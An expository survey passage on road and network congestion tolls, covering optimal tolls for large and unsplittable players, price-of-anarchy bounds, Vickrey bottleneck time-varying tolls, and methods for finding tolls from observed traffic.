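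Yang and Zhang (2008), in *Existence of anonymous link tolls for system optimum on networks*, independently proved that optimal tolls exist when large players share a network with ordinary drivers. They note that marginal-cost pricing would require different tolls for different users, whom the authority cannot tell apart. Suppose a company controls 70% of the traffic in the Pigou network and ordinary drivers make up the rest. At the optimum, let all the ordinary drivers and $0.2$ units of the company's traffic use the fast road. One more ordinary vehicle delays others by $0.5$, while one more company vehicle delays vehicles outside the company by only $0.3$. A common toll of $0.3$ on the fast road is enough to sustain this optimum. Ordinary drivers all take the fast road because its cost to them, including the toll, is $0.8$, compared with $1$ on the slow road. The company's marginal cost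 on the fast road is $0.5+0.2+0.3=1$, the same as on the slow road, so it has no reason to change its split.

According to Swamy, Yang and Zhang state their result for users who value time equally, but their proof extends to users who value it differently. Swamy's program also covers mixtures of large and negligible users, with the squared term included only for the large ones. Zhang, Yang and Huang (2008), in *Multiclass multicriteria mixed equilibrium on networks and uniform link tolls*, prove that common tolls exist for several classes of users who weigh travel time against other costs.

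### Why the equilibrium may not be unique

Swamy's theorem shows that the target is an equilibrium, but there may be others. The proof of uniqueness for negligible users compares two equilibria $f$ and $g$ under the same fixed tolls. With splittable players, each player and edge adds a term

$$\bigl(f^i_e\,\ell_e'(f_e)-g^i_e\,\ell_e'(g_e)\bigr)\,(g^i_e-f^i_e).$$

If latency functions are linear, the slope is a constant $a_e$ and the term equals $-a_e(f^i_e-g^i_e)^2$. This is never positive, so the proof still works and the load is unique when all slopes are positive. For other latency functions, the term can be positive, and then the proof fails. Suppose a player has $0.2$ units on an edge in $f$ and $0.3$ in $g$, and the slope is 2 in $f$ and 1 in $g$. The term is $(0.4-0.3)\cdot0.1=0.01$.

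Swamy notes that some networks have several equilibria, even with a single origin and destination. Swamy also cites two cases where the equilibrium is unique: parallel roads, and players of equal size who all make the same trip. In other cases with nonlinear delays, an authority that has computed Swamy's tolls still has to check for unwanted equilibria.

### Unsplittable players

Now suppose each player has one vehicle or data stream that must follow a single path. Robert Rosenthal introduced such games, now called *congestion games*, in 1973. Each player picks one of several permitted sets of resources, such as the edges of a path, and the delay on a resource depends on how many players use it.

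Fotakis and Spirakis study a version of the Pigou network with an even number $n$ of players. The fast road takes time $k/n$ when $k$ players use it, the slow road always takes time 1, and the optimum puts half the players on each. With a toll $\tau$ on the fast road, a player there stays if $1/2+\tau\le1$. A player on the slow road stays if $1/2+1/n+\tau\ge1$, because switching would add one more player to the fast road. Any toll from $1/2-1/n$ to $1/2$ therefore makes the optimal split an equilibrium.

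With two players, any toll from 0 to $0.5$ makes the optimum an equilibrium, and any toll strictly between these values makes it the only one. At a toll of exactly $0.5$, both players taking the slow road is also an equilibrium, which raises total latency from $1.5$ to 2.

Marginal-cost tolls can fail to make the optimum an equilibrium, as another example from Fotakis and Spirakis shows. Two players choose between two roads with delays $0.5x$ and $1.25x$. The optimum puts one player on each road. The fixed marginal-cost tolls for that load are $0.5$ and $1.25$, so the player on the second road faces a delay plus toll of $2.5$, which drops to $1.5$ if they join the other player. Both end up on the first road. A toll of $0.75$ on the first road alone makes the optimum the only equilibrium.

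Harks and Schwarz's duality theorem applies to players who take the load as given. In the discrete Pigou network, such players would treat the fast road's delay as $0.5$ whatever they did, so they would accept the even split only at a toll of exactly $0.5$. Players who see their own effect accept it over a range of tolls. Harks and Schwarz prove that if delays never fall as load rises, any tolls that implement a load for load-taking players also implement it for unsplittable players who see their effect. When an unsplittable player switches routes, the delay stays the same on edges common to both routes and cannot fall on the new route's other edges, so the new route's total delay plus toll is at least what it would be if delays were fixed.

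The argument doesn't apply to splittable players, because they can take some of their traffic off an edge to speed up the rest. This is why a toll of $0.5$ is too high for two splittable players in the Pigou network.

### A minimal load that tolls cannot implement

For negligible users with positive delays, tolls can implement exactly the minimal loads. Harks and Schwarz's Proposition 5.6 shows that minimality is not enough when players cannot divide their traffic. Two players share eight resources, and each must choose one of three sets:

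| Player | Set in the target | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6 or 1, 3, 7 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 8 or 1, 2, 5 |

The target puts one player on every resource. Every other combination of choices puts both players on some resource, so the target is minimal.

Suppose the players take the load as given, and write $t_r$ for the delay plus toll on resource $r$. Player 1 prefers the target set only if $t_1+t_3\le t_6$ and $t_2+t_4\le t_7$. Player 2 prefers it only if $t_5+t_6+t_7\le t_3+t_4$ and $t_6+t_7+t_8\le t_1+t_2$. Adding all four inequalities and cancelling gives

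$$t_5+t_6+t_7+t_8\le0 ,$$

which is impossible when delays are positive.

No positive prices can enforce the target here, because an average of feasible loads always costs less. If each player could put a third of their traffic on each of their three sets, resources 1 to 4 would still carry a load of 1, but resources 5 to 8 would carry only $2/3$. Total cost is linear in the load, so at least one player must have an option cheaper than their target set. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the feasible loads. Negligible users can divide in any proportion, so their feasible loads already include every average. Indivisible players can reach only some points of the hull, and there may be no prices that make the target at least as cheap as the unreachable points.

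For load-taking players whose delays on a resource are positive and the same for everyone, Harks and Schwarz prove that tolls implement a feasible load if and only if it is minimal within the convex hull of the feasible loads. An equivalent condition is that the load minimizes some smooth, strictly increasing, concave function over the feasible loads. Fixed emissions per vehicle give such a function, so tolls can implement the load with the least emissions. This holds even if players have different sizes, although the game without tolls may then have no equilibrium. The result doesn't guarantee that tolls can implement the load with the least total latency, because total latency is usually convex instead of concave.

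Players who account for their own effect on delays may still sustain the target in the eight-resource game. If each resource's delay equals the number of players on it, they do so without tolls. Each player's cost is 4 at the target. Because the alternatives involve sharing resources, both of player 1's cost 4 and both of player 2's cost 5, so neither player gains by switching. But if a resource's delay stops rising after the first player, switching slows nobody down and the four inequalities apply again. Harks and Schwarz conclude that tolls cannot implement every minimal load for unsplittable players, even when there are only two.

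Several classes of games have no such gap. If all players have equal amounts of traffic and start from the same place, tolls can implement every minimal load, even when the destinations differ. The same is true when all players choose from the same matchings, which are ways of pairing up items, and when players choose trees that connect a common root to every node. In these games, the part of the hull at or below the target has only whole-number corners, and the players can produce the load at each corner, so a minimal target is the only point in that part of the hull.

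Harks and Schwarz prove that tolls can implement every feasible load in a *matroid game*, even if different players experience different delays on the same resource. In these games, each player's permitted sets of resources have a fixed size and satisfy an exchange rule, so that a player can move from one set to another by swapping resources one at a time. Examples include choosing any three of ten servers or one of several parallel roads.

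### Cost-balancing tolls

Fotakis and Spirakis consider players who all travel from the same origin to the same destination and value time equally. They call tolls *cost-balancing* if, under the target load, delay plus toll is the same on every path whose edges all carry traffic and no lower on any other path. Their algorithm is the longest-path method that minimizes revenue when users are negligible, except that it sets tolls on unused edges high enough to keep everybody off. No player pays more in tolls than the delay on the slowest path whose edges all carry traffic under the target load.

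Because these tolls work at frozen delays, they implement any target without cycles. Fotakis and Spirakis also prove that they do so uniquely if the network is series-parallel and every latency function strictly increases. Suppose some other load were an equilibrium, and consider the smallest piece of the network that contains both edges with more players than the target and edges with fewer. This piece must consist of smaller pieces in parallel, with too many players on one and too few on another. A player on the overcrowded piece has a higher delay plus toll than at the target. The other piece contains a route on which every edge has at least one player too few, so if the player moved there, the route's delay plus toll would be no higher than at the target. The player would gain by switching, so the other load cannot be an equilibrium.

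The result can fail on other networks. In Fotakis and Spirakis's example, four players cross a twelve-edge network with linear delays. The cost-balancing tolls make the optimum, with a total latency of 92, an equilibrium, but they also allow an equilibrium with a total latency of 104, in which the players crowd onto two routes that cross in the middle.

Finding out whether an authority needs tolls at all can be hard. Fotakis and Spirakis consider two players on a series-parallel network with linear delays, where the optimum is already an equilibrium. They prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether the optimum is the only equilibrium or another equilibrium has at least $1.2$ times its total latency. Their proof uses a chain of road pairs in which the worse equilibrium exists only if the numbers that set the roads' delays can be divided into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such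 a division exists is itself hard.

When players have different origins or destinations, optimal tolls may not exist. Fotakis and Spirakis report that Ioannis Caragiannis, Christos Kaklamanis and Panagiotis Kanellopoulos found a game with linear delays in which, under any fixed tolls, some equilibrium has at least $1.2$ times the optimal total latency. The same three researchers found tolls that make every equilibrium optimal on parallel roads with linear delays, provided that all players value time alike. *On the Existence of Optimal Taxes for Network Congestion Games* shows that if players value time differently, some of these parallel-road games have no such tolls. Tolls that make at least one equilibrium optimal still exist whenever all players share an origin.

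### The best guarantees when the optimum is out of reach

If an authority cannot make every equilibrium optimal, it can try to limit how bad the worst one is. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues computed the price of anarchy under several kinds of toll in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019), for polynomial latency functions with nonnegative coefficients. A *local* toll depends only on the edge's own latency function and perhaps its current load. A *global* toll may also depend on the rest of the network and on players' trips.

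| Tolls | Linear delays | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 | 41.54 |
| Global | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Best local, varying with load | 2.012 | 5.101 | 15.551 |
| Best local, fixed | 2.15 | 5.33 | 18.36 |
| Marginal-cost, varying with load | 3.00 | 13.00 | 57.36 |

The global figures come from earlier work by Caragiannis and colleagues and by Vittorio Bilò and Cosimo Vinci. For linear delays, local tolls come within 1% of those figures, and the authority doesn't have to recompute the tolls when drivers change destination. Paccagnan and colleagues find the best local tolls by solving one linear program for each power of $x$, then combining the results using the coefficients of the edge's latency function.

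With unsplittable players, marginal-cost tolls do worse than no tolls. The toll on an edge with $x$ users is $(x-1)(\ell_e(x)-\ell_e(x-1))$, which is the delay that one user imposes on the others. The optimum is always an equilibrium under these tolls, but there can also be much worse equilibria.

When loads are indivisible, a marginal-cost toll can turn an arrangement with three times the optimal total latency into an equilibrium. Suppose two streets, $A$ and $B$, each have a delay equal to the number of drivers on them. Driver 1 can take $A$, or can take $B$ and then a private detour of length 2. Driver 2 can take $B$, or can take $A$ and then a private detour of length 2. At the optimum nobody takes a detour and each trip takes 1. If both drivers take their detours, each trip takes 3. Without tolls, driver 1 would then switch to $A$ and share it with driver 2, for a delay of 2. The marginal-cost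 toll adds 1 to that, for a total of 3, so driver 1 has no reason to switch, and neither does driver 2.

Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, prove that the ratio of 2 for linear delays is the best that any efficient method can guarantee, unless P = NP. This holds even for a central planner who can assign every player's route. When every resource has the latency function $\ell$, it is NP-hard to guarantee a total latency within any factor of the minimum smaller than

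$$\rho_\ell=\sup_{x}\frac{\mathbb{E}[P\,\ell(P)]}{x\,\ell(x)},$$

where $x$ is a positive whole number and $P$ is a random number from the Poisson distribution with mean $x$. The denominator is the total latency when exactly $x$ players use a resource. The numerator is the expected total latency when their number is random with the same average. For $\ell(x)=x$, the expectation of $P^2$ is $x^2+x$, so the ratio is $1+1/x$. It is largest at $x=1$, where it equals 2.

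Paccagnan and Gairing also construct tolls that come as close to this limit as the authority wants. They solve a convex program in which players may divide their traffic and the Poisson expectation replaces each resource's total latency $x\,\ell(x)$. The solution determines tolls that vary with load. The guarantee holds at equilibrium and also for players who learn over time with no regret. Simulating such players under the tolls and keeping the best outcome is therefore an efficient algorithm with the same guarantee. Tolls with a better guarantee of this kind would give a better algorithm, which the hardness result rules out unless P = NP.

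These are worst cases over all games with a given type of delay, but congestion on real roads often adds little to the travel time on an empty road. If every resource has a latency function $\alpha x+\beta$ with $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ at most $q$, the ratio is $1+q$ instead of 2. For example, if each road takes 10 minutes when empty and each vehicle adds a tenth of a minute, $q$ is about $0.01$, so the tolls guarantee total latency within about 1% of the optimum.

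### How fragile the worst equilibria are

The two drivers on their detours are indifferent to switching, since each would pay 3 either way. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that the same holds for the worst equilibria under any local tolls that depend linearly on the latency functions. If a game reaches the price of anarchy exactly, each player is indifferent between their current choice and their choice at the optimum, as long as the others stay put. The example suggests why. If the drivers strictly preferred their detours, the detours could be longer, and the equilibrium would be worse compared with the optimum.

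Hill and colleagues measure how strongly players prefer an equilibrium by its *stability margin*, the total extra cost players would face if each switched alone to their optimal choice, divided by total latency at the equilibrium. They give a linear program that bounds the price of anarchy for each margin. They solved it for eight players with cubic delays under no tolls, marginal-cost tolls, and the best fixed and varying local tolls. In every case, the bound fell as the margin rose. An authority can use the same tolls without knowing the margin.

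In the two-driver example, shortening each detour from 2 to 1 lowers the ratio from 3 to 2 and raises the margin from 0 to $0.5$. In general, a margin of $S$ corresponds to a ratio of $3/(1+S)$.

Hill and colleagues infer that the worst equilibria are likely to be rare, and that players can escape them by randomizing among equally good choices. With detours of length 2, a single random switch is enough. If driver 1 moves to $A$, driver 2's cost rises to 5, and driver 2 can then cut it to 1 by moving to $B$, which completes the optimum. But this works only when drivers are exactly indifferent. With detours of length $1.9$, each driver's cost is $2.9$ for staying and 3 for switching, so each strictly prefers to stay, and total latency is still $2.9$ times the optimum.

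## Tolls for traffic that changes over time

Every model so far gives each edge a single load, as if traffic flowed at the same rate all day. These models leave out two features of a morning rush. Queues form when traffic arrives faster than a road can carry it, and they take time to clear, so a driver's delay depends on who arrived earlier. Drivers can also avoid the worst of the queue by leaving home earlier or later, but a toll that is the same at every hour doesn't encourage them to.

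### The Vickrey bottleneck

William Vickrey introduced the standard model of a traffic queue in 1969. An edge has a fixed travel time $\tau$ and a capacity $\nu$, the rate at which vehicles can leave it. If vehicles enter faster than $\nu$, the excess waits in a queue, first come, first served. A vehicle that joins behind $q$ others takes $\tau+q/\nu$ to cross the edge. The model assumes that the queue takes up no space, so it never blocks the roads behind it.

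Suppose 6,000 drivers all want to get to work at 9:00 through one bottleneck with a capacity of 3,000 an hour. Each hour early costs a driver 10, each hour late costs 20, and each hour in the queue costs 16. The fixed travel time is the same for everyone, so we can leave it out.

The only choice is when to leave. The usual definition of equilibrium, given in *Time-Equitable Dynamic Tolling Scheme For Single Bottlenecks* (2020), is that drivers of the same type all have the same cost and no other departure time would cost them less. The first and last drivers meet no queue, because nobody is ahead of the first and the last can time the trip to arrive just as the queue clears (*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, 2025). The first driver's only cost is for being early and the last driver's is for being late, so these two costs must be equal. The rush lasts two hours, so if the first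 driver is $x$ hours early, then $10x=20(2-x)$ and $x=4/3$. The rush runs from 7:40 to 9:40, and everyone's cost is $13.33$.

For a driver who arrives at exactly 9:00, the same cost must come entirely from queueing, which means a 50-minute wait behind 2,500 vehicles. This queue forms when drivers set out at 8,000 an hour until 8:10 and about 1,333 an hour after that. Their costs total 80,000, half from queueing and half from arriving early or late.

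*Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) studies drivers who want to pass a bottleneck at different times. No queue forms if the bottleneck's capacity is at least the rate at which they want to pass. If the capacity is lower and public transport costs less than driving at the worst of the rush, some drivers take public transport.

### The toll that removes the queue

The queueing is pure waste, because the bottleneck lets through 3,000 vehicles an hour with or without a queue. An authority can replace each driver's wait with a toll of the same value, equal to $13.33$ minus the cost of being early or late:

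| Time of passing | Cost of being early or late | Wait without the toll | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | 13.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 8:20 | 6.67 | 25 minutes | 6.67 |
| 9:00 | 0 | 50 minutes | 13.33 |
| 9:20 | 6.67 | 25 minutes | 6.67 |
| 9:40 | 13.33 | 0 | 0 |

Drivers now set out at a steady 3,000 an hour and nobody waits. Every passing time between 7:40 and 9:40 costs $13.33$, and any other time costs more, so nobody gains by leaving earlier or later. Drivers still arrive over the same two hours, and each bears the same private cost as before. The 40,000 they used to lose in the queue is now revenue. The authority doesn't need to know the cost of queueing to set this toll, as long as drivers dislike queueing more than arriving early.

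A constant toll would not change when people cross, because everyone has to cross at some time and would pay the same toll whenever they did. *Economics of a Bottleneck* (Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey, 1985) compares the continuously varying ("fine") toll with a "coarse" one. In the example, a coarse toll consisting of a single charge of $6.67$ between 8:20 and 9:20 removes half the queueing and raises 20,000, provided that drivers waiting for the charge to end don't block those willing to pay it. Each driver's cost is again $13.33$.

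Private costs stay the same only because all drivers are alike. Van den Berg and Verhoef (2010) find that when the costs of queueing and of being early or late vary continuously across drivers, tolls can leave a majority better off even if the authority keeps the revenue. Drivers who value time more do not always gain more.

### The optimum on a network with free departure times

On a network, drivers may choose a route as well as a departure time. One way to model both choices is to divide time into short steps and copy every junction once for each step. A road that takes three steps then connects each copy of its first junction to the copy of its second junction three steps later. This makes the problem static, and Yang and Meng used the multipliers of its linear program as tolls. But the number of copies grows with the number of steps, and the result is only approximate if time is continuous.

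Frascaria and Olver (2019), in *Algorithms for flows over time with scheduling costs*, solved the problem in continuous time for identical users with one origin and one destination. Their optimum minimizes the total cost of travel time and of being early or late. The algorithm repeatedly finds the fastest path through the remaining capacity and fills it. Later paths may undo parts of earlier ones. It then picks a cost limit $C$, uses each path only while a trip along it costs at most $C$, and adjusts $C$ until all users fit.

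Suppose the 6,000 drivers also have a second road, which takes half an hour longer and has a capacity of 1,000 an hour. The extra half hour costs each of its users 8. Being early or late costs at most $c$ during a period of $c/10+c/20=0.15c$ hours, so $C$ must satisfy

$$3000\cdot0.15\,C+1000\cdot0.15\,(C-8)=6000 .$$

The solution is $C=12$, with no queue on either road. The main road carries 5,400 drivers, who arrive between 7:48 and 9:36, and the longer road carries 600, who arrive between 8:36 and 9:12.

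The tolls again come from a dual problem. It assigns each junction $v$ and time $t$ a number $\pi_v(t)$, such that a user who is at $v$ at time $t$ cannot finish the trip for less than $C-\pi_v(t)$, tolls included. If travel time costs $\alpha$ an hour, the toll for entering the edge from $v$ to $w$ at time $t$ is

$$\max\{0,\ \pi_w(t+\tau_{vw})-\pi_v(t)-\alpha\tau_{vw}\}.$$

At the origin $\pi$ is zero, and at the destination its value at any given time is $C$ minus the cost of arriving then, or zero if the difference is negative. In the example, the toll for drivers who arrive at 9:00 is therefore 12 on the main road and $12-8=4$ on the longer one. With a single road, the formula gives the classic bottleneck toll.

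Frascaria and Olver's tolls make the optimum an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. Suppose traffic comes off one road faster than a short road ahead can carry it, and a longer road has room for everyone. The optimum fills the short road and sends the remaining traffic down the long one. For both groups to have the same cost, the toll on the short road must equal the value of the time it saves. But then everybody taking the long road is also an equilibrium. Roads with constant delay cause the same problem in the static model.

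Frascaria and Olver prove that the authority can rule out the other equilibria if it can divide each road into lanes, change the division over time and toll each lane separately. High tolls on some lanes then keep traffic on every road from exceeding its optimal rate, and the optimum is the only equilibrium that stays within these limits. They concede that such tolls are far from realistic, and leave open whether simpler tolls would work.

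### Which loads can tolls implement?

Graf and colleagues ask which time-varying loads tolls can implement, whether or not those loads are optimal. Their target $u$ specifies the rate $u_e(t)$ at which traffic enters each edge $e$ at each time $t$. Users may differ in origin, destination and value of time. They choose routes but not departure times, because the model fixes the rate at which each class of users sets out. Tolls may vary over time but are *anonymous*, meaning everyone who enters an edge at the same moment pays the same toll.

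The static duality theorem fixes delays at their values under the target. Fixing them is even more useful when traffic changes over time, because a driver's delay on one road determines when they reach the next. If other drivers changed routes, the driver might reach a later road at a different time and find a different queue and toll. Graf and colleagues therefore fix the travel time on every edge at every moment at its value under $u$, so a driver's route and departure time determine when they enter each edge.

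With travel times fixed, the master problem is to find the cheapest way to carry all the traffic without exceeding the target on any edge at any time:

$$\min_h\ \sum_w\int \Psi_w(t)\,h_w(t)\,dt\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_e(t)\le u_e(t)\ \text{ for every edge } e \text{ and time } t .$$

Here $h_w(t)$ is the rate at which users of one class set out on a particular route at time $t$, and $\Psi_w(t)$ is the cost of that trip before tolls. $g_e(t)$ is the rate at which all these users would enter edge $e$ at the frozen travel times. The problem is *infinite-dimensional* because its unknowns are functions of time and there is a separate limit for every moment. Each limit has its own multiplier, so each edge gets a toll that varies over time.

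Freezing travel times creates a difficulty that the static problem doesn't have. Suppose that under the target, nobody enters a certain road while its queue drains. A vehicle that entered at any time in that period would leave just as the last of the queue cleared. If the master problem sent traffic in then, all of it would leave at that same instant, and the next road would have no finite rate of entry. Graf and colleagues exclude such flows from the master problem. The multipliers alone might then fail to deter drivers from the excluded routes, so in the proof they raise the tolls on edges at times when the target sends no traffic into them.

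### Why strong duality needs a proof

If tolls implement the target, the target solves the master problem and the duality gap is zero, by much the same argument as in the static case. Finding tolls for a given target requires the converse, which depends on *strong duality*, meaning that some solution of the master problem and some multipliers have equal objective values. Strong duality always holds for a finite linear program with an optimal solution, but it may fail for an infinite-dimensional one.

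Graf and colleagues give a counterexample with one origin, one destination and a junction between them where drivers can go around a loop. Each road, including the loop, takes one unit of time. In the target, half the drivers go around once, a quarter twice, an eighth three times, and so on without end, so the average trip takes 4 units. The target is optimal because it is the master problem's only feasible solution, but no tolls implement it. Under any tolls, the travel time and tolls for going around once add up to a finite total. Drivers who go around often enough exceed that total in travel time alone, so they would rather go around once.

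For several destinations, Theorem 4.4 *assumes* strong duality with bounded multipliers. It also requires the target to use only finitely many routes and users' costs to be bounded above. Under these assumptions, bounded tolls implement the target if and only if some solution of the master problem has exactly the target load.

### One destination

If all users share a destination, a simpler test replaces the master problem. By Theorem 4.9, if strong duality holds, tolls implement a load if and only if no traffic spends time travelling around a cycle through the destination. If every road takes some time, then no traffic may leave the destination. A driver who continues past the destination could save time by stopping there, and tolls cannot make up for the extra time because they cannot be negative.

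Unlike in the static model, cycles elsewhere do not prevent tolls from enforcing the target. Suppose drivers reach a junction between 8:00 and 9:00, and the target sends them all around a one-hour loop before they take the last road. Static tolls could not produce this detour. With tolls that change over time, the authority can charge more for the last road until 9:00 than an hour is worth to any driver, and nothing afterwards. Drivers then prefer to go around the loop once and take the road for free. They return to the junction an hour later, so their trip never repeats both a place and a time.

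For one destination, Graf and colleagues also prove strong duality when a single number bounds the cost of every trip in every feasible solution of the master problem (Theorem 4.20). Such a bound exists when users weigh travel time against tolls and the target's traffic lasts for a limited time, as in a rush hour. The test for cycles through the destination then fully determines whether tolls can make the target an equilibrium, under technical conditions that Vickrey's model satisfies.

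If users also have the same costs, the authority can construct the tolls explicitly with a version of the longest-path method that Fotakis and Spirakis use for static tolls. These tolls can change continuously if travel times do, but differences in how users value time can force sudden jumps. Suppose two roads take 1 and 2 hours, users value an hour at 3 or at 1, and the target always puts half the traffic on each road. While high-value users are in the majority, some of them must take the slow road, so the fast one needs a toll of 3. Once they are in the minority, some low-value users must take the fast road, so the toll has to drop to 1. Graf and colleagues leave open how to compute tolls for such mixed populations in general.

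### Several destinations

With more than one destination, the results are conditional because it is not yet known when strong duality holds. If it holds and the other assumptions of Theorem 4.4 are met, bounded tolls can implement any load in which no traffic leaves any destination or travels around a cycle that takes no time. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because in some implementable loads traffic passes through one person's destination on the way to another's.

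Tolls cannot sustain other patterns, even if no driver ever leaves their own destination. In an example from Graf and colleagues, drivers from one origin are bound for either $A$ or $B$. A direct road leads to each destination, and connectors run between them in both directions. Every road takes an hour. The target sends the drivers bound for $A$ through $B$ and those bound for $B$ through $A$, so everyone travels for two hours instead of one. No tolls can sustain this because the combined travel time and toll on the two connectors would have to be zero or less. The same obstacle arises in the static model when two streams of traffic pass each other on connectors.

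In the static model with positive delays, tolls can always implement the optimum because the optimum is a minimal load. Graf and colleagues report in a follow-up paper that this also holds for traffic that changes over time if there is a single destination, under suitable assumptions about how traffic moves. With several destinations, tolls can fail to implement the optimum, even in Vickrey's model. An authority that runs a whole city's network therefore cannot assume that anonymous tolls exist that make the best traffic pattern an equilibrium.

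### Fixed tolls on roads with queues

An authority may not be able to vary its tolls over the day. Rosner and colleagues study the effects of fixed tolls in Vickrey's model when traffic from one origin to one destination sets out at a constant rate and all users value time equally. Without tolls, travel times are the same in every equilibrium, and after a finite time the network reaches a *steady state*, in which every queue stays constant or changes at a constant rate. With fixed tolls, travel times can differ between equilibria, and the network may not reach a steady state in finite time.

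Tolls let drivers overtake, because a driver on a fast tolled road can get into a queue ahead of someone who left earlier on a slow free road. Drivers' choices then depend on what people behind them will do. Without tolls, someone who sets out later never affects those who left earlier.

In one example, drivers can reach a junction by a road that takes no time but has a toll of 2, or by a free road that takes 1 unit of time. A bottleneck beyond the junction has a capacity of 1, and 2 units of traffic set out per unit of time. In one equilibrium, everyone pays the toll. The queue grows by 1 per unit of time, so a driver who sets out at time $t$ waits for $t$ and bears a total cost of $t+2$. Taking the free road would save the toll but add 1 unit of travel time and 1 unit of waiting, because the queue would be longer by then, so the total cost would be the same.

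In another equilibrium, everyone takes the free road. The queue starts one unit of time later, and the driver who sets out at time $t$ has a cost of only $t+1$. Nobody gains by paying the toll to get ahead. Every driver's cost therefore differs by 1 between two equilibria under the same tolls, whereas in the static model users' costs are the same in every equilibrium under fixed tolls.

A second example never reaches a steady state. The toll on the fast road is now 1, and the road has a capacity of 1. Traffic enters it at a rate of $1.5$ at first, then $1.2$, then about $1.07$, and so on. The wait there rises towards half a unit of time, and the remaining gap shrinks by two thirds in each phase. After five phases the wait is within about half a percent of its limit, so the difference hardly matters in practice. Rosner and colleagues find the same behavior for every toll between 0 and $1.6$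 on that road.

Steady states still exist under fixed tolls, and Rosner and colleagues give a linear program that computes one. Traffic stays in this state if the right queues are already in place and extra traffic feeds them until the first drivers from the origin have filled the network.

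## Finding tolls without knowing the latency functions

To compute tolls with the dual program, an authority must know the delay on every edge at the target load. If the target has never occurred, nobody has measured those delays. The authority can still post tolls, count the resulting traffic, and revise the tolls.

### Searching for one toll

Suppose the authority wants a load of $0.3$ on the fast road of the Pigou network. It doesn't know the road's latency function, but it knows that a higher toll means less traffic and that the right toll is between 0 and 1. It can try the midpoint, keep the half of the interval that must contain the answer, and repeat:

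| Toll | Load that results | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | raise the toll |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | lower it |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | raise it |
| 0.6875 | 0.3125 | raise it |
| 0.71875 | 0.28125 | lower it |

The tolls approach $0.7$, and after ten observations the remaining interval is less than $0.001$ wide. An authority that knows the latency function is linear needs only the first two observations, because they determine the line "load equals 1 minus toll", which gives $0.7$.

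In a larger network, a toll on one edge pushes traffic onto others, so the authority can't search edge by edge. It could instead correct all tolls at once according to the gap between the load $f_e$ and the target $u_e$, much as in the rule from Cole and colleagues' existence proof. If users value time alike, such corrections have a mathematical justification. Let $\Phi$ be the Beckmann potential and define

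$$D(\tau)=\min_f\Bigl\{\Phi(f)+\sum_e\tau_e(f_e-u_e)\Bigr\}.$$

This function is concave, and tolls that implement $u$ maximize it. Its partial derivative with respect to $\tau_e$ is the observed excess $f_e-u_e$, so we can tell from the traffic counts how to change the tolls to increase the function.

The difficulty is choosing the step size. In the Pigou example, raising the toll by half the excess load at each step gives tolls of $0$, $0.35$, $0.525$, $0.6125$ and so on, halving the distance to $0.7$ each time. If the authority instead changes the toll by twice the excess, the toll ends up alternating between $0.6$ and $0.8$ forever. The right step size depends on the slopes of the latency functions, which the authority doesn't know.

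### Cutting away wrong guesses

Bhaskar and colleagues found a method that needs no step size and comes with a bound on the number of observations. The authority knows the network, the demands and the target. In each *query* it posts a toll on every edge and learns the equilibrium flow, but not the delays. The flow could come from real roads or a traffic simulator. If the latency functions are linear and strictly increasing, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find tolls that implement the target exactly, or to establish that none exist.

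Each edge $e$ has latency $\ell_e(x)=a_ex+b_e$, with $a_e$ and $b_e$ unknown. The method searches for the latency functions and the tolls together, so a guess consists of three numbers per edge, $(a_e,b_e,\tau_e)$. The truth is the actual $a_e$ and $b_e$ and tolls that implement the target. The search uses the *ellipsoid method*, a general algorithm for finding a point that satisfies many linear inequalities. It starts with a ball large enough to contain the truth and tests the center. If the center is wrong, the algorithm needs a linear inequality that the truth satisfies and the center violates. This inequality rules out at least half of the ball. The algorithm then encloses the rest in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it and tests the ellipsoid's center.

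Bhaskar and colleagues show how to get such an inequality from every failed guess. Let the current guess be $(\hat a,\hat b,\hat\tau)$. The authority posts $\hat\tau$ and observes a load $g$ that differs from the target $u$.

Suppose first that $u$ would not be an equilibrium even if the guess were right. Then some commodity's target traffic uses a path $P$ that, according to the guess, costs more than another path $Q$. In truth $u$ is an equilibrium under the right tolls, so

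$$\sum_{e\in P}(a_eu_e+b_e+\tau_e)\ \le\ \sum_{e\in Q}(a_eu_e+b_e+\tau_e).$$

The loads $u_e$ are known, so this constraint is linear in the unknowns $a$, $b$ and $\tau$. The true values satisfy it, but the guessed values do not.

Suppose instead that $u$ would be an equilibrium if the guess were right. Equilibrium loads are unique, so the observed $g$ cannot also be an equilibrium according to the guess. Some commodity in $g$ therefore uses a path $P$ that the guess makes dearer than another path $Q$. But real users chose $P$ at the posted tolls, which means that

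$$\sum_{e\in P}(a_eg_e+b_e+\hat\tau_e)\ \le\ \sum_{e\in Q}(a_eg_e+b_e+\hat\tau_e).$$

Now $g$ and $\hat\tau$ are known, and the inequality is linear in $a$ and $b$. Again the truth satisfies it and the guess doesn't.

Three guesses for the Pigou network, chosen for illustration rather than by the ellipsoid method, show both kinds of cut. For simplicity, assume the authority knows that the slow road has latency 1 and leaves it untolled.

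- The guess $a=2$, $b=0$, $\tau=0.4$ fits the target, since the fast road would cost $0.6+0.4=1$ at a load of $0.3$. The authority posts $0.4$ and sees a load of $0.6$. If the guess were right, the fast road would cost $1.6$ at that load and its users would leave. They stay, so $0.6a+b+0.4\le1$.
- The guess $a=0.5$, $b=0.3$, $\tau=0.4$ satisfies that inequality, but the fast road would cost only $0.85$ at the target load, and nobody would stay on the slow road. The truth must satisfy $0.3a+b+\tau\ge1$. This cut comes from the target alone, without a new observation.
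- The guess $a=0.5$, $b=0.15$, $\tau=0.7$ satisfies both inequalities. The authority posts $0.7$, sees a load of $0.3$, and stops.

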